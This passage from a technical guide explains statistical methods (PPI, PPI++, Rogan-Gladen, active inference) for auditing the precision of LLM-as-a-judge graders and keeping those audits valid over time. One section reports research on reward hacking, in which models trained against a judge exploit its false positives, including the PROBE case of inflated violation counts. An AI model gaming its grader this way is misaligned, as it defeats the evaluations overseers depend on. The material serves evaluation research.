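With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the debate labels are not used. The difference in brackets averages to zero over random samples, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also makes this point.

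The weight that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the debate and expert labels divided by the variance of the debate labels. In the example, this is 0.028 / 0.0564, or about 0.5. The audit above would then give 78.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 79.5%. The variance per audited item falls to 0.146, about 9% less than with expert labels alone, and the standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.7 points. (Most papers compare the audited items with the unaudited ones instead of the full list. That multiplies the best weight by 0.9 here but gives the same estimate.)

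Experts would confirm 83% of the positives that the debate accepted and 33% of those it rejected. The best weight, 0.5, is the difference between these two shares. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to estimating those two shares separately and combining them in proportion to the size of each group. A team could get the same 9% by deciding in advance to audit 188 items that the debate accepted and 12 that it rejected.

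### Why the saving is so small

The share of the variance that PPI++ removes equals the squared correlation between the debate and expert labels among the grader's positives. Three versions of the example, all with a true precision of 80%, show how tuning affects it:

| Situation | Pseudo-precision | Squared correlation | 200 audited items are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate errs independently of the grader | 76% | 0.43 | 326 |
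| Grader before tuning | 89% | 0.21 | 248 |
| Grader after tuning | 94% | 0.09 | 217 |

Tuning the grader on the debate labels removed many of the positives that the debate would have rejected, and the labels distinguished good positives from bad ones through those rejections. If a grader copied the debate perfectly, all its positives would have "yes" labels, so the labels would not reduce the amount of expert auditing needed.

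The agreement rate is a poor guide to the saving. After tuning, the debate and the experts agree on 82% of the positives, but a debate that accepted every positive would agree with the experts on 80% and produce no saving.

PPI can use any prediction, though, and the team may have a better one than the debate's verdict. The three risk strata from the previous section had precisions of 95%, 60% and 15%. If the team used those percentages as predictions, the squared correlation would be 0.41, and 200 audited items would be as informative as about 318 audited without PPI. Splitting the audit across the strata in proportion to their size gives the same gain, and doing both doesn't increase it.

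### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An older method answers a different question. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a grader, it is

base rate = (share marked positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the grader marks 20% of the items positive. Its sensitivity (recall) is 80%, and its specificity (the share of truly negative items that it rejects) is 95%. The formula gives (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 20%, the correct base rate.

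The formula gives the share of all items that are truly positive, not the grader's precision, which is the share of its positives that are right. It also needs expert labels on some of the grader's negatives. A team that has audited both positives and negatives can estimate precision directly from the audited positives.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't distinguish the classes. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Suppose the true base rate is 20% and a weak grader accepts 25% of truly positive items and 15% of truly negative ones. Then J is 0.10, and the grader accepts 17% of the collection. With the correct specificity of 85%, the formula gives the right base rate. An audit estimate of 83% would instead give a base rate of 0%, and an estimate of 87% would give 33%.

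A team can use the formula to estimate precision by treating the grader's positives as the whole population and the debate as the test. The same calculation gave an impossible 106% earlier, when it used benchmark error rates. With the debate's true rates on the positives (97.5% sensitivity and 20% specificity), it gives (0.94 + 0.20 − 1) / 0.175 = 80%. But the estimate is very unstable because the denominator, J, is only 0.175.

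### Which correction is more precise

The next table gives standard errors for 200 expert labels, assuming there are enough model labels that they add no uncertainty. For the base rate, the experts label a random sample of the whole collection, and the model labels are the grader's verdicts. For precision, the experts label a random sample of the grader's positives, and the model labels are the debate's verdicts.

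| Method | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| PPI | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Model labels help much more in estimating the base rate than in estimating precision, because the grader's verdicts separate the two classes fairly well across the collection. Precision depends only on the grader's positives, where the verdict is always "yes", so only the debate's weaker signal can help separate the classes there.

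The table's ranking of the three corrections holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI's large-sample variance is never higher than Rogan-Gladen's, and equals it only if the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible with this information.

In their simulations, each dataset had 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and the judges were right on 60% to 80% of the items in each class. When a judge was equally accurate on both classes, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the PPI intervals. With a 60% accurate judge, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

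Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, treated a random tenth as the human labels, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

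An ordinary interval from those 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so even the best method gained nothing from these judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Correcting the judges' verdicts was still far better than using them uncorrected, which in several cases gave intervals that never contained the true win rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why PPI++ works better with a poor judge. As J approaches zero, so does the best weight, and PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels. Rogan-Gladen instead divides by a number close to zero. In a test on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judges' estimated J values for one model's answers were 0.09 and 0.18, and the Rogan-Gladen interval for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

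The consequences were worse when Fiedler compared that model with a second one. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but Rogan-Gladen, using one set of error rates for both models, estimated that it was 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the judge, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true difference. A team comparing two graders should therefore audit each one's output separately, and even then be cautious about a small difference.

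Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen, because it can reuse old human labels after the base rate changes. In their simulation, 50% of the test items were truly positive, while that share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased, but Rogan-Gladen did not, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets. This helps a benchmark publisher who has one labelled set and keeps testing new models. It doesn't help with a one-time audit, because a random sample from the list of positives has the same mix of true and false positives as the list, apart from chance.

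Lee and colleagues also derive when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be at least 85% accurate when the base rate is 50% and, by the same formula, at least 89% accurate when the base rate is 20%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The error rates can be worth estimating for their own sake. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The test detects acceptable models less often than PPI does, but it also shows whether a judge's problem is missed failures or false alarms. With the judge's true error rates, the test outperformed every practical method, including PPI. Having to estimate those rates from 100 human labels therefore weakened the test substantially, even with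 10,000 judge labels.

### The limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The squared correlation therefore limits the saving for all these methods.

They also prove that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, the square of that correlation is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Roughly, if the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, even in the best case a rejected answer is as likely to be the judge's mistake as the model's.

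For a precision audit, the evaluated model is the grader, its score is its precision, and the judge is the debate. The example narrowly fails the theorem's condition because the debate agrees with the experts on 82% of the positives, while the grader is right on 80%. A more general version of the theorem covers this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, using the judge can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. The debate is wrong on 18% of the positives and the grader on 20%, so ε is 0.9 and the limit is 2.2. The actual reduction is a factor of about 1.1, or about half the limit.

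Dorner and colleagues found the same on real benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The largest possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be far more accurate than the model it evaluates. It also assumes uniform random sampling, so an audit that oversamples risky items could do somewhat better.

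More model labels can't make up for a shortage of expert ones. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a cheap judge against a stronger model that stood in for experts. When the stronger model labelled 5% of the items, calibration uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the total variance. A team in that position should spend extra money on expert labels rather than more debates.

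To plan an audit, a team can multiply the usual sample size by one minus the squared correlation. In the example, a margin of 5 points would take about 225 labels instead of 246, saving about $1,000 at $50 a label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives fuller formulas and an R package. If the predictions are uninformative, its formulas reduce to the classical ones, so a cautious team can budget for the usual sample size.

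### Very small audits

The best weight is unknown in practice and has to be estimated, which is unreliable with only a few labels. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) shows that the weight is essentially the slope of a regression of expert labels on model labels, and such slopes are unstable in small samples. The paper also finds that PPI++ can be less accurate than human labels alone when those labels are scarce. Using the same labels to estimate both the weight and the precision can also introduce a small bias.

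The problem is worse for a tuned grader, because the debate rejects only 6% of its positives. An audit of 15 would include none of these rejected positives about 40% of the time, leaving no slope to estimate. If it included exactly one, the experts' verdict on that item would determine the weight, which would be about 0.8 if they also rejected it and about −0.2 if they confirmed it.

Eyre and Madras shrink the estimated weight towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to individual labels. On a collection of research datasets, their method matched or beat both PPI++ and human labels alone. The team could also fix a weight before the audit, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but that weight may not be the most efficient one.

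Arawjo built similar protection into evalstats, a free Python package for analysing AI evaluations, and described it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 per condition. The minimum of 15 is a practical cut-off based partly on simulations and partly on Eyre and Madras's findings, and it does not guarantee that 15 labels are enough.

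Arawjo also gives rules of thumb for deciding whether a judge is worth including. In simulations, using a judge with a squared correlation of 0.4 was like having about one and a half times as many human labels, while at 0.2 the gain could be negligible. The debate in the example has a squared correlation of 0.09, so by this standard the team should report the plain audit. Before tuning, the figure was 0.21, which would have been borderline.

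A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. In the example, the debate and the experts would agree on every item in a 15-item audit about one time in twenty. PPI would then have no excess to subtract and would return the original 94%. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing the addition. The added items leave the average excess at zero but give the judge a nonzero error rate in the formula.

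Some teams might also use the expert labels to train a new model that predicts the rest. This is a valid use of PPI, but the predictions for the audited items will look too accurate if the model was trained on those items' labels. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this with 200 labelled items out of 2,000, the same numbers as in the example. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting divides the labelled items into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. It raised coverage to 94%.

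### Auditing where the prediction is probably wrong

PPI takes a random sample and uses predictions only in the calculation. Active statistical inference also uses them to choose the items. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item a higher chance of an expert label if its prediction is more likely to be wrong, and then compute

estimated precision = (1/N) × Σ [ fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ ]

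The sum runs over all N positives. Here fᵢ is the prediction for item i, yᵢ is the expert label, πᵢ is the item's chance of selection, and ξᵢ is 1 if the experts audited the item and 0 otherwise. An unaudited item contributes its prediction. An audited item also contributes a correction, scaled up to represent similar items that the experts didn't see. For example, an audited item that the experts reject contributes 1 − 10 = −9 if its prediction is 1 and its chance of selection is one in ten.

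The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the PPI estimate, and the two are equal if every item has the same chance of selection. Setting every prediction to zero gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from the previous section.

In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, Zrnic and Candès saved up to 80% or more of the labels that a classical analysis would have needed. The gain in a precision audit depends heavily on the predictions. These are the standard errors for an average of 200 audits in the invented example, assuming the team knows the error rates it needs:

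| Prediction for each positive | Chance of selection | Average number of audits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 200 at random | 2.8 points |
| The debate's verdict | In proportion to its expected error | 178 accepted by the debate, 22 rejected | 3.0 |
| The likelier verdict in each risk stratum | In proportion to its expected error | 54 low, 123 medium and 23 high risk | 2.5 |
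| The probability of being right in each stratum | In proportion to √(p(1 − p)) | 107 low, 68 medium and 25 high risk | 2.0 |

Using the debate's verdicts makes the estimate slightly worse than one from a plain random audit, because the formula gives the verdicts full weight and they are too weakly related to the expert labels to justify it. The risk strata do better because they separate good positives from bad ones. The last row has the same numbers of audits and the same standard error as Neyman allocation, so a team that has already stratified its audit well has little to gain from the more elaborate formula.

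The third row also gives few audits to high-risk items, whereas an audit that samples in proportion to error risk would audit them most. If 85% of the items in a stratum are wrong, the best yes-or-no prediction for each is "no", which is wrong only 15% of the time.

All of this depends on knowing where the predictions fail. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure. Shared false positives make it harder, because the grader and the debate may both be confident about them. If such an item has a 1% chance of selection and the experts audit and reject it, that one verdict lowers the estimate by 5 points. Drawing part of the sample at random from all the positives limits the problem, as it does in a stratified audit.

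## When an audited figure stops holding

The audit in the invented example put precision at 80% for one version of the grader, at one threshold, on one collection of 10,000 items. That figure stays valid for the 2,000 positives in that collection. But most teams keep using a grader on new items, where its precision may be very different.

### A lower base rate

Precision falls when truly positive items become rarer, even if the grader is as good at recognizing them as before. If b is the base rate and the false-positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the grader accepts, then

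precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

The grader in the example has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. At a base rate of 20%, its precision is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. In a new collection of 10,000 items with a base rate of 5%, the grader would accept 400 of the 500 positive items and 475 of the 9,500 others, so its precision would be 400 / 875, or 46%.

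| Base rate | Share of items marked positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 91% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |

A team that knows both of the grader's error rates can update the precision estimate without new labels. If the share marked positive drops to 8.75%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of 5%, and the formula above then gives a precision of 46%. But an audit of positives alone doesn't provide those error rates, and they may change.

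Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that each rate describes a single class, so a change in the mix of classes doesn't affect it. But the rate can change if the items within the class change. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge's Youden's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

Changes in a grader's error rates can also raise its precision. The precision of Caldwell and colleagues' judge of security agents fell to 72% when violations became rarer. It would have fallen to about 42% if the judge's error rates had stayed the same.

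### A new model, prompt or threshold

Any change to the grader produces a new list of positives. Lowering the threshold, for example, adds items that had no chance of being in the audit.

A newer or larger model may not be a better grader. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as judges on four datasets with human labels. Only two of 18 significance tests between neighbouring versions showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The best judge also differed between datasets, so a team can't rely on another team's ranking of judges.

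Two versions of a grader with similar average scores can still disagree on many items. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) re-scored about 1,500 chatbot answers with a different Gemini model, as if the provider had replaced the judge without notice. The average correctness score moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 30% of the individual scores changed.

The code that reads the model's reply is also part of the grader. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But the software recorded any unreadable opening verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

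Retuning a grader for today's items can make it worse on older ones. Shahidi and colleagues retuned the judge for one of Meta's coding agents after the agent's workflow had changed. Agreement with later outcomes, measured by Scott's pi, rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 current code changes but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 older ones. The precision of the judge's "pass" verdicts can be calculated from the published counts:

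| Code changes | Old judge | Retuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Current (17) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Older (16) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

These samples are tiny, and the labels record whether engineers merged a change, not whether an expert approved it. Still, the old judge's lower precision on current changes fits judge drift, which *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fixed judge agreeing less with people because the items have changed.

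If the grader changes but the collection doesn't, the team can keep part of its audit. Suppose a new version also marks 2,000 items positive, 1,700 of which the old version accepted too. About 170 of the 200 audited items will be among those 1,700, and they are a random sample of that group. The experts then need to label only a sample of the 300 new positives, say 30. If they had confirmed 145 of the 170 and now confirm 18 of the 30, the estimated precision is (1,700 × 145/170 + 300 × 18/30) / 2,000, or 81.5%. This saves 170 labels, but it works only if the team didn't use the audited items to build the new version.

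### Using the audited items to improve the grader

An audit that finds 40 errors can help the team fix the grader, but the same items can't then be used to measure the revised grader's precision. Suppose the team writes rules that reject all 40 of those errors and half of the other 360 false positives, without losing any true positives. Precision will be 100% on the audited items but only 1,600 out of 1,780, or about 90%, on the whole list.

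To avoid this, the team can split the audit at random before anyone looks at the labels. It might use 100 items to find and fix errors and seal the other 100 until it has finished revising the grader. If experts confirmed 80 of the sealed 100 for the original grader, the interval would run from 71% to 87%, compared with 74% to 85% if they confirmed 160 of all 200. If the revised grader only removes positives, the sealed items it still accepts are enough to estimate its precision. If it also adds new positives, experts have to label a sample of those too.

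The sealed part can be used only once, because a team that revises the grader again after a disappointing result has started tuning on it. Jarmak also recommends keeping closely related items, such as paraphrases or several answers to the same question, on the same side of the split.

A team that audits regularly can use every label first to test the grader and then to tune it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this with the judges that check its short explanations of why a viewer might like a show. Each week, Netflix tests the judge on a new human-labelled sample, then adds that sample to the tuning data.

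### A model trained against the grader

When a grader's verdicts are the reward for training another model, that model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, including outputs it accepts wrongly. The grader's precision can then fall even if neither the grader nor the base rate has changed.

Suppose the grader in the example accepts 80% of wrong answers that cite an invented source, but only 3.5% of other wrong answers. If 2% of wrong answers cite an invented source, the overall false-positive rate is 5%. If training raises that share to 30%, the false-positive rate becomes 26% and precision drops from 80% to 43%.

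Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, observed a model exploiting a judge in this way. They trained a small model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking assistant to break its rules. An LLM judge checked for violations of four of the 20 rules, including one that required explicit confirmation before the assistant changed a booking. Under one training method, the judge's reported violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302, but a check written in code confirmed none of them.

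The judge was poor to begin with, with precision on the four rules ranging from 0% to 65% when measured against two annotators who agreed almost perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training multiplies existing false positives than that it ruins a good grader. A second training method, which used the ranking of the rewards but not their size, produced no such rise in false positives.

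*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, points out that a false positive matters only if the model can find the outputs that trigger it. A better judge may reduce exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against non-reasoning judges exploited them severely, while models trained against reasoning judges scored better with a separate, stronger judge. But that judge was also a language model, so some of the improvement could come from errors that both judges share.

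An audit done before training can't measure any of this. The team has to sample positives from the trained model's outputs, and sample again if training continues.

### Mistakes by the experts

Suppose experts confirm 95% of the grader's true positives and 10% of its false ones. A precision of 80% will then appear as

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%

At these rates, the audit underestimates precision when it is above 67% and overestimates it when it is below. The audit cannot show that a grader is excellent, because even one with perfect precision would appear to have 95%.

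Choi and colleagues show how to reverse the calculation when the experts' error rates are known. Here the result is (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. The correction is rarely worth making for an error this small. With 200 audited items, the uncorrected estimate is typically off by about 3.5 points from bias and sampling error combined. If the team must first estimate the experts' error rates from 50 true and 50 false positives, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points.

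Adding experts is a better remedy. If two experts label each item and a third settles their disagreements, the audited figure would be 80.0%, assuming all three have these error rates and err independently. The first two would agree on about 89% of the items.

An audited figure is unreliable if the experts make the same mistakes as the debate, which is likely if they all read the debate first. The debate accepted 320 of the grader's 400 false positives. If its arguments persuaded the experts to accept 30% of those 320, and the experts made no other errors, the audited precision would be 85%. Adding a second expert who had read the same transcript wouldn't help much.

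High agreement between the experts could hide the problem. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five crowdworkers applied was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

Some disagreement between labelers comes from the question itself. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified chatbot replies to users who had disagreed with the chatbot. The experts' kappa was 0.91 on whether the reply explicitly apologized, but only 0.54 on what became of the disputed claim. An LLM judge's kappa with an expert on the second question was 0.52, so the labels give little reason to think the judge was worse than another expert.

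A clearer rule sometimes fixes this. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking a draft guideline for gaps before annotators see it, because otherwise the gaps become apparent only after experts have spent time interpreting the guideline differently.

For other criteria, such as whether a joke is offensive, there may be no settled answer. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models agreed least with people on the items that divided people most. Much of a grader's apparent error may therefore come from items with no clear right answer. As with items that experts can't decide, the team can report a range for precision, counting the split items first as correct and then as errors. If the team later adopts a stricter rule, the experts have to relabel the affected items, because the old labels were based on a different definition.

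### Signs that a new audit is due

A new model, prompt, threshold, written rule or source of items justifies a new audit. Other changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, and a team can watch for these with little effort.

The easiest sign to monitor is the share of items that the grader marks positive. If the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, this share falls from 20% to 8.75%, which is obvious within a few hundred items. But a rise in the false-positive rate can offset this. If the base rate falls to 15% while the false-positive rate rises to 9.4%, the grader still marks 20% of items positive, but its precision falls to 60%.

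The team can also keep debating a sample of the positives and track the share that the debate rejects. An increase suggests that the grader is making new mistakes that the debate can detect. The rejection rate won't reveal false positives that the debate also accepts. If 400 extra errors of this kind lowered precision to 60%, the share rejected would drop from 6% to 5.5%, which looks like a slight improvement.

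If the grader produces a score, a change in the distribution of scores can reveal an unfamiliar kind of item. Checking the distribution can miss cases like the one Li found, where many scores changed but the average hardly did. The check is also misleading when a model trains against the grader, because scores then rise while precision falls.

Another check is to run the grader regularly on a fixed set of items that experts have already labelled. Because the items stay the same, any change in the verdicts must come from the grader. The set should include some items the grader rejected, because otherwise the check would miss a new version accepting items the old one rejected. With a set of 200 items, and one re-scored for every five new items, Li's method detected the change of Gemini model in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With a set of 50, and one re-scored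 for every 20 new items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A fixed set can't be used to detect changes in the incoming items.

If the team tests for change after every new item, the test has to account for the repeated checks, as ATLAS's intervals do. When Li ran a standard 5% significance test continuously on streams in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on the other.

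None of these signs replaces reading the items. Netflix's reviewers repeatedly found problems that the agreement figures would not have shown, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

### One large audit or several small ones

Suppose the team is limited to 200 labels for a year in which new items keep arriving. It could use them all in January or audit 50 positives each quarter.

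If precision stays at 80%, the four small audits together give the same standard error as the large one, 2.8 points. But the team knows less at the start, because an interval from 50 labels is about twice as wide as one from 200. Each round also adds fixed overhead, such as finding and briefing the experts.

If precision drops to 60% in July, anyone relying on the January audit will still assume 80% for the rest of the year. In the third small audit, experts will probably confirm about 30 of 50, with an interval from 46% to 72%, which is a clear warning. A drop from 80% to 75% would probably go unnoticed in audits this small.

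Much larger repeated audits are possible when labels are cheap. Netflix has at least three trained raters check about 300 explanations a week. At $50 a label, that would cost at least $45,000 a week. The team gets an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This threshold allows for weeks with unusually hard items, but a judge can get worse without triggering an alert if the raters disagree a lot. No alert occurred during the five-week test that Kong and colleagues report, so they have not yet seen how well the system responds to a real decline.

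No schedule is likely to suit every grader. Kleinkop and colleagues compared updating a judge's prompt at set intervals with updating it when its recent errors passed a limit, and neither approach was best in every setting. They also assumed immediate, reliable human feedback on every item, which a team with 200 labels doesn't have.

A single large audit is better for a finished collection, or when someone has to make one big decision at the start. For a grader in continuous use, it makes more sense to use about half the labels at the start and a quarter at mid-year, and to keep the rest for the first unplanned change, such as a provider replacing the model.
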